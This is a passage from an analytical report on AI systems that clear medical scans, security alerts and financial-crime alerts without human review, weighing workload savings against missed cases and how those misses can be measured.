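Dembrower and colleagues reported a more optimistic result in a 2020 study included in the review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*. They simulated a program with a "no radiologist" stream for women with the lowest scores and extra tests for women with high scores whom two radiologists had cleared. They concluded that the program could skip human reading for many women without missing any cancer that radiologists would have found, and that the extra tests could catch some cancers the radiologists had missed.

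The loss also depends on how developers choose the cutoff. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes a 2023 simulation by Dahlblom in which the cutoff was a score that would exclude about half of all examinations. Eisemann and colleagues report that Vara's cutoffs were meant to tag about 60% of mammograms as normal. When developers choose a cutoff this way, they set the workload in advance but still have to find out how many cancers the system misses.

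A threshold that works well in one hospital may not suit another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The AI did well on 115,973 archived mammograms, but when researchers ran it in the background at 12 working sites, the data differed enough that they had to recalibrate its thresholds. A rule-out device with an outdated threshold could start dismissing riskier mammograms even if its software hadn't changed.

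The American data give reason not to assume that European results apply in the United States, where only one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. If the software removes a mammogram from that radiologist's workload, no one reads it. Ambinder's group had earlier found that the software did not significantly improve cancer detection at their hospital, so no clear gain would have offset the nine lost diagnoses. Of the 18 interval cancers that the radiologists missed, the software rated eight as low-risk and marked the right spot in only three.

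### Removing scans in a working program

A Spanish trial called AITIC tested removing human readers from some examinations in routine screening. It covered 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024, and Elías-Cabot and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination. Under the AI strategy, an AI system called Transpara classified low-risk examinations as normal without a human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

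Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose by about 15%, from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. For every 31,301 women, that is roughly 30 more cancers detected and 220 more women recalled. All the recalls came from the roughly one-third of examinations that radiologists still read, so they recalled about one in seven of those women.

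PRAIM's simulation had predicted a lower recall rate. One possible reason for the difference is that AITIC's readers saw the software's marks from the start, while Vara's safety net raised an alert only after a radiologist had judged the mammogram unsuspicious.

Detection and recalls both rose for two-dimensional mammograms but stayed about the same for tomosynthesis (three-dimensional mammograms). Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* describes the results as consistent across both types, but by Allegretto's figures only the workload results were.

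Two radiologists still read every examination under the standard strategy, so they could find a cancer in an examination that the AI strategy removed. This protected the women in the trial, and it is also the right way to count the cancers that removal alone would miss. Neither Allegretto nor Radiology Business gives that count or any figures for interval cancers. The 15% gain in detection can't substitute for either, because it combines the cancers lost through removal with those gained through the software's marks. Elías-Cabot and colleagues want automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI before any program adopts such a workflow.

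In September 2026, Vara announced that it had become the first company with CE certification for an AI that reports screening mammograms as normal with no radiologist reading them. The certification allows Vara to sell the device in the European Union. At least one radiologist still reads each mammogram that the AI does not report as normal, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara sets a separate cutoff for each site and watches for changes in the mammography equipment. This monitoring can reveal that the software has begun to clear more mammograms than usual. To find cancers among the cleared mammograms, a screening program still needs later diagnoses or a second look at a sample, similar to the rescreening that American laboratories must do for negative cervical smears.

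### Gains and losses for different patients

An AI can raise the number of cancers a program finds while some women lose a diagnosis that they would otherwise have had. The total changes by

cancers found only with the AI − cancers found only without it

A net gain of 30 detected cancers could mean 30 gained and none lost, or 50 gained and 20 lost. A randomized trial such as MASAI can't distinguish these cases, because each woman receives only one kind of screening and nobody knows what the other kind would have found. Researchers can count gains and losses separately if they apply both strategies to the same mammograms and also follow up the women whom only one strategy selected.

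In PRAIM's simulation, the safety net accounted for 204 diagnoses, compared with 20 cancers on tagged mammograms. But these are different women, and diagnosing one early does not help another whose tumor keeps growing. The cancers may also differ in how dangerous they are. About 30% of those found through the safety net were DCIS, some of which would never have caused harm, whereas the seven cancers that the software dismissed in the Swedish simulation were all invasive. A program could therefore find more cancers and still prevent fewer deaths, although none of these studies suggests that this has happened.

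Comparing the whole package with screening without AI also makes removing the human reader look better than it is. A German program could keep the safety net and still have radiologists read the tagged mammograms, which would find both the 204 cancers and the 20. The safety net's success is therefore a reason to use it, but removing the reader has to be justified by the reading time and needless recalls that this saves.

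Saving radiologists' time can still justify removing the human reader. A program with too few radiologists might screen women less often, or turn some age groups away, if every mammogram needed two readers. Eisemann and colleagues expect the workload to grow as guidelines extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies. If 170 hours of a radiologist's time can find more than one cancer elsewhere, moving those hours will save more patients than it harms. A program that uses the saved time to cut its budget has no such benefit to offset the missed diagnoses.

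### Chest X-rays

Breast screening software looks for one disease, but a chest X-ray can show many kinds of problem, such as a broken rib, a tumor or a misplaced tube. Some findings are trivial and others need action the same day, so a simple count of misses can mislead.

*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) compared the severity of misses by a commercial AI and by radiologists at four Danish hospitals. The researchers collected one X-ray from each of 1,961 patients. Two chest radiologists, who did not see the AI's results, decided that 1,231 of the X-rays had findings worth reporting. The hospitals' original reports had missed the findings on 158 of these. The researchers then set the AI's cutoff so that it missed the same number, and a radiologist graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the AI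 or a report.

| Severity of the missed finding | AI | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

A finding was critical if, for example, the grader would have called the referring doctor immediately or explicitly recommended follow-up imaging. The AI missed almost twice as many of these, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner suggests that radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the AI does not. This matters because a shadow that means little in one patient can be urgent in another.

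The AI therefore had to be more sensitive than the radiologists to miss no more critical findings than their reports did. It needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4%, which means missing about 57 abnormal X-rays instead of 158. It could still save work, correctly clearing 53% of the normal X-rays at a sensitivity of 98% and 25% at 99.9%. One radiologist did all the severity grading, so the exact counts depend on that person's judgment, but the grader had no way to favor the AI or the reports.

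The X-rays came from hospital patients, most of whom had a finding. At 98% sensitivity, the AI would have cleared about 410 X-rays, of which about 25, or one in 16, had a finding. Letting the same software clear X-rays without a human reader would be much safer in a healthier group.

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a different product, which ran in the background for a year at five NHS hospital sites while radiologists reported all 63,083 X-rays as usual. The AI classified 12,422 as normal, and expert reviewers found that it had missed something clinically significant in 31 of them. The paper gives the miss rate as 0.05% of all X-rays, but the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400, among those the AI called normal. The review started from disagreements between the AI and the radiologists, so the 31 can't include findings that both missed.

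Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that hospitals check quality by looking for discrepancies between readers, but these audits disappear once no radiologist reads the X-ray. They suggest that radiologists continue to report a random selection of X-rays that the AI called normal. This would also keep radiologists in practice at recognizing a normal chest, which may become harder if they see only abnormal ones.

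Nash and colleagues also found no agreed definition of "normal". Some studies count X-rays with minor or long-standing changes as normal and others don't, so two products with the same stated accuracy may clear quite different patients. Even with a truly normal X-ray, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan, so an automatic report that ignores the doctor's request could give false reassurance.

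When a person has to read every X-ray, reports are often late. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that about 330,000 X-rays in Britain have waited more than 30 days for a report. If using AI to remove normal X-rays shortens that queue, a patient with a tumor may start treatment weeks earlier. The January 2026 review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that AI could on average identify over 40% of normal examinations, but that few studies had tested this under real conditions.

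### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, long before the patient notices anything, so doctors advise regular checks. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, an AI that examines photographs of the retina in a general doctor's office. If it detects more than mild damage, it directs the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise it recommends another test in 12 months, and no specialist needs to look at the photographs.

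Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary care sites before the FDA's decision. It detected about 87% of the patients with more than mild damage and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. It wrongly cleared about one in eight patients with the disease, a higher share than in any of the mammography simulations above.

The AI's missed cases are more acceptable than they sound because many people with diabetes never go for the recommended eye examination. For them, the AI is the only test they get, and the 87% of cases it detects are a gain. But a patient who would otherwise have seen a specialist can lose a diagnosis, as in breast screening. The damage usually develops slowly, so a repeat test a year later may still catch it in time, but only if the patient comes back and the AI does not repeat its mistake.

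### What regulators allow

The rules differ between countries. Nash and colleagues report that the Lithuanian-founded company Oxipit has a CE mark for software that reports chest X-rays as having "no abnormality". Such reporting is currently illegal in Britain because the rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off the report.

The FDA treats triage software as a class II device, its middle level of risk. Triage software may not remove cases from the reading queue, so the maker of a rule-out device can't rely on a triage clearance and has to show the FDA separately that the scans the device removes can safely go unread.

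Vara's European certification seems to be the first regulatory clearance anywhere for an AI that closes a breast screening case, as The Next Web reports. The FDA has allowed autonomous diagnosis in another field, placing IDx-DR in a new category for software that diagnoses diseases of the retina.

First Read, a newer AI product from Aidoc, falls between assistance and dismissal. It analyzes chest X-rays and writes a preliminary report, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). In June 2026 the FDA gave it Breakthrough designation, which speeds up the review of promising devices but is not an approval. The X-ray stays in the queue, so First Read is not a rule-out device. But if it overlooks a tumor and drafts a normal report, the patient depends on the radiologist examining the image closely enough to notice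 the error.

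## Security alerts closed before an analyst sees them

Security companies already use software to close millions of alerts that nobody has read, a practice that regulators have only begun to allow for medical cases. A security operations center (SOC) is the team that handles security alerts and watches an organization's computers and accounts around the clock. Detection tools send their alerts to a central system that also stores searchable logs from across the network. First-tier analysts review each alert and either close it or escalate it to more experienced colleagues.

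In many false alarms, a detection rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern, but the activity is legitimate in that organization. Tsegai and colleagues call these "benign triggers". For example, a burst of commands on a server at night may come from an intruder or from an administrator doing maintenance, and the alert looks the same either way. To tell them apart, an analyst has to search the logs for what else happened around that time. Language-model agents can run such searches, so they are obvious candidates for automating the first tier.

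### Five agents and one known attack

In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, which tests how well such agents decide whether to dismiss or escalate an alert. An agent receives one alert from a simulated company network and can search the surrounding logs freely before deciding.

The sample contains 1,247 alerts from four days, 225 of them from a staged attack. Most of the attack alerts come from the intruder exploring the target. Guessing folder names on a web server produced 126, and scanning a WordPress site for weaknesses produced 94. Another three come from scanning network services, and two from the attacker gaining administrator rights.

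The researchers compared five common ways of organizing an agent's work. All five used the same search tools and language model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

| Method | How it works | Attack alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Runs a few searches, then decides | 91 (40%) |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the previous result | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54%) |
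| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its own decision | 115 (51%) |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision | 158 (70%) |

The simplest method did best, although it still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. CoVe processed more than six times as much text as Direct-Prompt and missed the most.

These percentages measure missed alerts, not missed attacks. All 225 alerts came from one campaign, and even CoVe escalated 67 of them. An analyst who followed up any of those 67 might have uncovered the whole intrusion. The same miss rates would be far more worrying for an attack that sets off only one or two alerts.

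The methods also made different mistakes. All five dismissed the same 26 attack alerts, but at least one escalated each of the other 199. A team that escalated an alert whenever any method did would miss 12% of the attack alerts, and its analysts would read 143 false alarms. At $20 per review, these would cost $2,860, a small price for catching 65 more attack alerts than Direct-Prompt does alone.

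### Why the agents dismissed attack alerts

Tsegai and colleagues analyzed the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations. The clearest pattern was that ReAct and Direct-Prompt were much more likely to dismiss an attack alert when none of their searches returned a record. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts in those cases, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

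An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, perhaps because the agent chose the wrong time window or a term that appears nowhere else. Yet the agents often closed alerts on that basis. Across the five methods, when every search came back empty, 937 dismissals were correct and 211 were wrong.

Of the alerts the agents dismissed, 18.4% came from the attack, compared with 18.0% of all alerts in the sample. The agents would have done no worse by closing the same number of alerts at random.

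More searching could even do harm. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Some of the alerts with empty results may have been harder, with fewer related records to find. But on the 120 attack alerts for which both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct seems to have done worse overall largely because it more often found no records.

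The agent's searches returned nothing in only about a third of the 602 wrong dismissals. In the rest, the agent found some records and still closed the alert.

Letting an agent review its own decisions introduced more errors than it corrected. With Self-Refine, the agent changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 mistakes and making 79 correct decisions wrong. With CoVe, it changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. In 74 of the 95 Self-Refine changes, the agent had found no new records and only reinterpreted those it already had.

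Self-Refine's review mainly added false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65, at a cost of about $1,140 in analysts' time. CoVe's review reduced the number of escalated attack alerts from 121 to 67. CoVe's mistakes were much more dangerous, but a count of wrong decisions alone would not show this.

The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it. Depending on the method, they made between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before dismissing as before escalating. They should investigate more thoroughly before a dismissal, because an analyst will check an escalated alert again but may never see a dismissed one. With four of the five methods, fewer searches returned records before a dismissal than before an escalation. With CoVe, for example, the averages were 1.7 and 2.6. Harmless events may leave fewer related records, which could explain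 part of that gap.

### Asking for more evidence before closing

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design a system called AIDA, which divides each investigation among several components. A language model called the Strategist chooses what to search for, and an ordinary program runs the searches and records whether each one succeeded, failed or found nothing. After at most five searches, the Strategist must make a decision and list the evidence for it.

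A second model, the Adversary, then looks for contradictions and gaps. It receives the decision and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, so that it doesn't simply follow it. A third model, the Judge, either makes the final decision or lists the missing evidence and starts another round, with a limit of three rounds.

The Judge can escalate an alert only with concrete evidence of malicious activity. It can close an alert only if it has evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation is complete enough to justify closing. Under its instructions, finding no related threats in the search results is not enough to close an alert.

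In one case, the Strategist found seven successful logins to an email account within three minutes and concluded with 95% confidence that they came from an attack. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins and no connections from outside the network, and that an email program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA dismissed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 230 alerts (18.4%) to analysts, and 12 of those were false alarms. It costs about 11 cents per alert, compared with about 2 cents for the cheapest of the five methods. A team with 10,000 alerts a week would pay about $1,100 a week for AIDA, the price of 55 human reviews.

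However, AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts about the website but only one of the other five, missing all three service-scanning alerts and one of the two about administrator rights. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, as the researchers acknowledge. But an intruder with administrator rights is much more dangerous than one guessing folder names, and the 3.1% miss rate counts both alerts equally. Three of the seven missed alerts were identical to harmless log entries except for the time and a process number, so better reasoning about the alert's own text could not have caught them.

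The debate between the models seems to have contributed little to catching attacks. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist wanted to escalate.

In a smaller test with 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack, the Strategist working alone missed four attack alerts, the same number as the complete system. It raised five false alarms, compared with one for the complete system, and used less than a fifth as much text. Most of the improvement in the miss rate therefore probably comes from how the Strategist searches and from its instructions to "treat dismissal as the higher-stakes decision" and to try other searches when the first ones return nothing. With AIDA, closing an alert took an average of 4.8 searches and escalating one took 2.3. The study did not test the instructions separately, but if they account for most of the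 improvement, a team could get much of the benefit without paying for the other models.

The evidence is also narrow. The five ordinary methods were tested on one attack with one model. That model is well behind those available in late 2026, and newer ones may handle empty searches better. AIDA's designers adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated network, then ran it on a second scenario with 337 alerts, 20 of them from an attack. AIDA missed one of the 20. The Strategist had searched for a web address that appeared only once and found only the original alert, and all three models agreed to close it.

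Results also depended heavily on the language model. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, AIDA caught only five of the 54 attack alerts in the smaller test. With Gemma4 31B, it caught all 54 but raised 31 false alarms.

Another reason to treat these miss rates with caution is that two detection rules, both triggered by web-server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the main sample and none of the harmless ones. Without using AI, a team that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed all the others would have missed five attack alerts, two fewer than AIDA, and raised no false alarms. Nobody could have been sure of this in advance, and on a busy public website most such errors may be harmless. But an analyst who had investigated the first few of these alerts would have known to look out for the rest, and none of the agents could learn in this way.

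### An alert-closing system in daily use

Sophos monitors other companies' networks, and its triage system, AACT, learns from analysts which alerts to close. In six months of live use, it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them before an analyst saw them. Turcotte and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 1.36%, which they say is less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week.

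Sophos estimates that rate by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed. Sophos has about 4,000 kinds of alert, and a purely random sample would consist almost entirely of the most common ones, so the company samples equally from each category.

Suppose that AACT closes 9,900 alerts of a common kind and 100 of a rare kind, and that only ten, all of the rare kind, are real. A random sample of 100 alerts would contain about one rare alert and would probably reveal no mistakes. A sample with 50 of each kind would contain about five real alerts, but the company would then have to weight the results by how common each kind is. Five real alerts in a sample of 50 rare ones imply about ten among all 100, so about 0.1% of all closures were wrong. Without the weights, the estimate would be 5%.

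Turcotte and colleagues do not describe how they weighted their sample, how many alerts it contained or how uncertain the 1.36% figure is. There were thousands of categories, so some must have contributed very few alerts.

The developers exclude AACT's own closures from its training data, which makes one of their results easy to misread. In a test on past alerts, AACT could remove 34% of the queue while missing 1.5% of the alerts that analysts had investigated. Turcotte and colleagues report a reduction of about 74% if they also count the alerts that AACT had already closed in live use. The 1.5% does not apply to this larger reduction because it excludes those earlier closures.

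A low false-negative rate can still mean many missed alerts. In the data that Turcotte and colleagues studied, analysts had investigated about 13% of alerts. If the same share of the 3.1 million alerts deserved an investigation, a false-negative rate of 1.36% would mean roughly 5,700 wrongly closed alerts in six months.

According to Turcotte and colleagues, the events behind the missed alerts had nearly always set off other alerts that AACT passed on to analysts, so most of the misses did not hide an incident completely. The two exceptions were the incidents mentioned earlier, which they traced to analysts' labeling mistakes.

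An intruder who sets off many alerts is harder to overlook, but less so when the AI's mistakes are related, as they often are. If an AI dismissed 40% of attack alerts and its mistakes were independent, it would have only about a 1% chance of dismissing all five alerts from an attack. But AIDA missed all three service-scanning alerts, and a single wrong label can lead AACT to close several alerts from the same attack. Escalating a later alert can also be too late. If the AI closes the alert about a stolen password and escalates the one about copied files, the team learns of the attack only after the files have been copied.

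The count of two incidents that AACT missed completely is also a minimum, because the researchers could learn of a missed incident only if one of its alerts was in the sample or somebody reported it later.

### Why the two miss rates differ so much

The rates of 1.36% and 40.4% measure different things. In ALERT-BENCH, a miss is a dismissed alert that came from the attack. At Sophos, a miss is a closed alert that an analyst would have investigated, so the rate leaves out any alert that AACT wrongly closed and an analyst would have wrongly closed too.

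AACT can also be made more cautious, because it gives each alert a score and Sophos chooses the cutoff according to how many misses it will accept. In tests on past alerts, an ordinary cutoff of 50% would have missed about 22% of the alerts that analysts investigated, compared with 1.5% at the stricter setting. The agents in ALERT-BENCH chose only between dismissing and escalating. All five methods escalated between 8.5% and 14.0% of the alerts, but 18.0% came from the attack, so each method would have missed some attack alerts even if every escalation had been right.

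The comparison is somewhat fairer in another of AACT's tests, which Turcotte and colleagues ran on alerts from the same family of simulated networks that ALERT-BENCH uses, published by the Austrian Institute of Technology. The labels in this test show whether an alert came from an attack, not how an analyst judged it. AACT missed 9.0% of the attack alerts, a much higher rate than at Sophos but far lower than the rates for the five ordinary agents.

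This is probably because AACT knew how earlier alerts had turned out. In this test, the researchers gave it the correct answer for each alert within 16 minutes of simulated time. A simple baseline that used only how often each type of alert had recently proved malicious missed 12.4%. Knowing an alert type's track record apparently helped more than being able to search the logs and reason about them. The comparison is imperfect because AACT's test covered all eight simulated networks, and a real team would not always have the correct answers so quickly.

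This also suggests that the agents in ALERT-BENCH faced an unusually hard task, because they judged every alert without colleagues to ask or past cases to consult. A company could give such an agent the history of similar alerts, which might make its miss rate much lower.

Relying on history has its own weakness, because attackers can adapt to whatever a team routinely dismisses.

### Ranking alerts instead of closing them

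A team that doesn't trust an AI to close alerts can have it rank them, so that analysts start with the most suspicious. Mayoral-Vilches tested this in *CTO* (October 2026) on the same Austrian data, using security models from his company, Alias Robotics. He sorted about 1.6 million alerts into 47,064 groups by computer, alert type and five-minute period. Of these groups, 1,621 were linked to an attack. He then used each ranking method to choose about a quarter of the groups for review, hour by hour.

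| Ranking method | Attack groups chosen for review | Attack stages found (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Small security model | 6.0% | 24 |
| Larger security model | 7.8% | 30 |
| Keyword rule | 27.3% | 24 |
| Groups with the most alerts first | 42.4% | 25 |

Choosing groups at random would have caught about 26%. The models did far worse, so they must have systematically ranked attacks near the bottom of the queue. When the review covered half of the groups instead of a quarter, the half chosen by the larger model contained only 12% of the attack groups, so a team that reviewed the other half would have found 88%.

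This is probably because many attack alerts in this data have dull names, such as a web-server error, and the sign of an attack is the large number of alerts. The models saw only the alert's name and a rough count, with no times, addresses or surrounding logs. Mayoral-Vilches reasonably concludes that a model cannot rank alerts usefully from so little information. The experiment doesn't show how well a model would do with more.

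The counting rule does less well in the last column. It found 42.4% of the attack groups but only 25 of the 48 attack stages, such as scanning or password guessing on a particular network, while the larger model found 30 stages. Raw counts favor stages that produce hundreds of alerts, but a single alert about a later stage may matter more to the team.

Many security teams already use risk-based alerting, a more careful way to rank alerts. Each alert adds to the risk score of a computer or user, and analysts receive a case only when the score passes a threshold. For example, a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each mean nothing alone, but all three on one computer within a day could point to an infection.

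*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested five ideas behind such scores on eight sets of alerts. It measured how often a randomly chosen real alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one. A result of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means every false alert ranked above every real one.

| What raises an alert's score | Average result |
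|---|---|
| Many different types of alert close together | 0.87 |
| Many alerts close together | 0.81 |
| A high severity level set by the rule's author | 0.72 |
| Alerts that do not recur at regular intervals | 0.57 |
| A rare type of alert | 0.48 |
| All five combined | 0.92 |

The combination worked well even where real alerts were scarce. In one set, which had 44 real alerts among 9,186, it ranked 43 of them in the top tenth. Ranking by severity alone would have put about 29 there. In another set, the combination put 50 of the 51 real alerts in the top tenth, while severity alone would have put about eight there.

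A score that treats rare alerts as riskier ranked the alerts in one set almost exactly backwards, at 0.07 or lower. That set came from the scenario that ALERT-BENCH uses. Counting nearby alerts ranked the same alerts almost perfectly. A team that closed frequent, repetitive alerts as noise would have closed most of the alerts from this attack.

But a different detection tool monitoring the same attack gave the opposite result. On its alerts, rarity over one day scored 0.99 and counting did little better than chance. A rule for which alerts to ignore may therefore work for one tool and fail for another in the same company.

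The best version, which averaged 0.92, scores alerts with a delay because it also considers alerts that arrive later, sometimes by half an hour or more. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75, barely better than severity alone. They consider this loss manageable, but it may not be for a team that needs to stop an intruder within minutes. All the attacks were simulated, and only one of the eight sets came from a real company's network.

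Uetz and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a method that needs more computing power, such as a language model, first show that it beats risk-based alerting. Their risk-based scoring handled 413 alerts per second on one processor core. ALERT-BENCH's published comparison does not include risk-based alerting, so a good result for AIDA there does not yet show that a team needs AIDA.

### What companies' figures leave out

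Companies that sell triage systems usually advertise how much work their products save. *CORTEX* mentions Radiant Security and Dropzone AI, which promise to investigate alerts from start to finish and much faster than people do. An AI can investigate every alert quickly and still close the wrong ones. Microsoft says more than 90% of the emails employees report are false positives, but that figure doesn't measure how many dangerous emails its agent closed.

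Reports from users also omit the number of real alerts that fell below the threshold. According to Uetz and colleagues, organizations that adopted risk-based alerting have reported 80% fewer alerts or, in one case, an 800-fold reduction. At another, the share of alerts that were real rose from 7% to 33%. These results are welcome if the missing alerts were harmless, but a filter that discarded half of all real alerts and 95% of the false ones would also shorten the queue and raise the share of real alerts in it.

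*CORTEX* describes a system of cooperating language-model agents developed by researchers at George Mason University and the company Fluency Security. The researchers report that it reduced the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2% and raised the F1 score for alerts that need action from 0.66 to 0.78. The F1 score combines the share of escalated alerts that are real with recall, the share of real alerts that the system escalates. The researchers list recall among their measures, but their results table does not give it separately.

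The miss rate cannbe calculated from the F1 score alone. A system could score 0.78 by catching every real alert but raising many false alarms, or by raising no false alarms but missing 36% of real alerts. The 14.2% false-positive rate is also unclear. The paper describes it as covering "non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth", which, taken literally, would be alerts that the system wrongly dismissed. A buyer would need to know which kind of error the figure measures.

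Sophos published much more than most companies do, including a miss rate, how it samples closed alerts and two incidents its system missed. But two of the three researchers worked for Sophos, and the company's own analysts judged the sample. An outside team could learn more by reviewing some of the closed alerts itself, without knowing which ones AACT had scored as safe.

Some positive results rest on very little data. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language-model agent made no mistakes, while a set of fixed rules caught only 75% of the real alerts. The test used six invented alerts. Four of them must have been real for the rules to catch 75%, so the agent caught only one more real alert than the rules did. An agent that missed 40% of real alerts, as the best of the five ordinary methods in ALERT-BENCH did, would catch all four about one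 time in eight.

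## Fraud and money-laundering alerts that never reach an investigator

Banks, like security companies, use software to decide which alerts their staff will read. Whether a bank can later count the software's mistakes depends largely on the crime. Cardholders often report fraud, but money laundering is rarely reported, because the customer moving the money wants nobody to notice and the victims of the original crime never see the account.

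*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports how long evidence of fraud took to arrive in one working fraud detection system. Only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. A bank that waits two weeks can therefore count most of the card fraud that anyone will ever notice. More than 90% of the defrauded accounts had another transaction within a day of the first fraud, so the bank can also use the wait to reassess a payment it approved in light of what followed.

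Waiting for evidence of a missed case helps much less with money laundering than with card fraud. If a bank's analysts cannot reasonably rule out laundering, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the national financial intelligence unit, which may pass it on to the police. The report records only a suspicion, and the bank may never learn whether it was right. In August 2026, the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* acknowledged that there is "no gold standard for labels" in this field. Banks train some models on past reports and others on internal escalations or on customers they dropped. If a bank reopens an alert that its AI dismissed, it gets an analyst's opinion, which is weaker evidence than a cardholder's complaint.

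### Where software dismisses payments and alerts

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a card company checks payments. The payment terminal checks the PIN and the balance, and a few strict rules block obviously fraudulent payments. The company authorizes the rest. Hand-written rules and a machine-learning model then score each authorized payment, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards.

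The model in this system never closes an alert, but a low rank has the same effect as a dismissal. One of the study's datasets contains 54 million payments over ten months, or about 180,000 a day. The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day, so a card ranked 101st gets no phone call.

Money-laundering checks start after the payment has gone through. A simple rule might raise an alert for any cash deposit above €10,000. According to the Dutch Banking Association, banks can train a "noise reduction" model on past alerts to estimate how likely a new one is to be worth reporting. The bank sets a cutoff, and the software closes every alert that scores below it without human review. Other models replace the rules and score all customers directly, so a customer who scores below the cutoff never triggers an alert.

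Analysts review the remaining alerts. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), which sets up this review as a task for language models, lists three choices: accept a harmless explanation, keep monitoring the customer, or open a deeper investigation. Monitoring postpones the decision, which can be useful if somebody looks again. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. The system's analysts said they could watch suspicious accounts with small transactions for a few weeks instead of dismissing them, and that such accounts often showed bad activity in that time. The bank then learns whether its suspicion was right, which it wouldn't learn by closing the alert.

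### Learning from late and incomplete fraud reports

A card-fraud model learns from two kinds of labels. Investigators provide labels within a day, but only for cards that the model flagged. Customers' complaints can involve any card, but they arrive late. If no complaint arrives within a set period, the company assumes that the payment was genuine. A fraudulent payment that the model didn't flag and the cardholder didn't notice therefore enters the training data labeled as genuine.

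Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how best to combine investigators' findings with the delayed labels, using more than 75 million real payments, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They trained a separate model on each and averaged the two models' scores. This method identified fraudulent cards more precisely than a single model trained on both kinds of labels together.

The model trained only on investigators' findings also chose alerts well, but it was by far the worst at ranking all payments from most to least suspicious. Its training data included few ordinary payments. Such a model may help a bank decide which customers to phone first but be unreliable for deciding which payments it can safely ignore.

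The researchers also tried a standard correction for selective labels, the problem that only checked cases have known outcomes. It multiplies each checked payment's influence in training by

overall chance of a check ÷ this payment's chance of a check

If investigators check one payment in 1,000 overall, a payment with a 50% chance of being checked gets a weight of 0.002, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance gets a weight of 1. This correction is meant to make the checked payments resemble all payments. But the model chooses payments for checking because they look fraudulent, so the correction reduced the influence of the most likely frauds and made the alerts less precise. The same correction worked when the researchers picked payments at random from those above €500.

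*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains which of these problems a bank can solve by waiting. If neither the delay nor which labels arrive depends on the model or the true answer, the measured error rate is only out of date. If labels are missing because of the model's decisions, the error rate stays biased however long the bank waits.

Even a delay in learning whether a decision was correct can be serious. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this delay the "blind period". Confirming a suspected problem with a model can take six months or longer, and fraudsters use that time to change their methods while keeping their payments statistically similar to honest ones. A bank that watches only for unusual shifts in its data may not notice the change.

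Late labels can also make a good detector look inaccurate. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a method for finding groups of fraudsters on a payment platform. Some of the users it flagged were not on the list of known fraudsters, so they would normally count as false alarms. But the case records of 20 accounts showed that all had since lost access, many because of later fraud cases.

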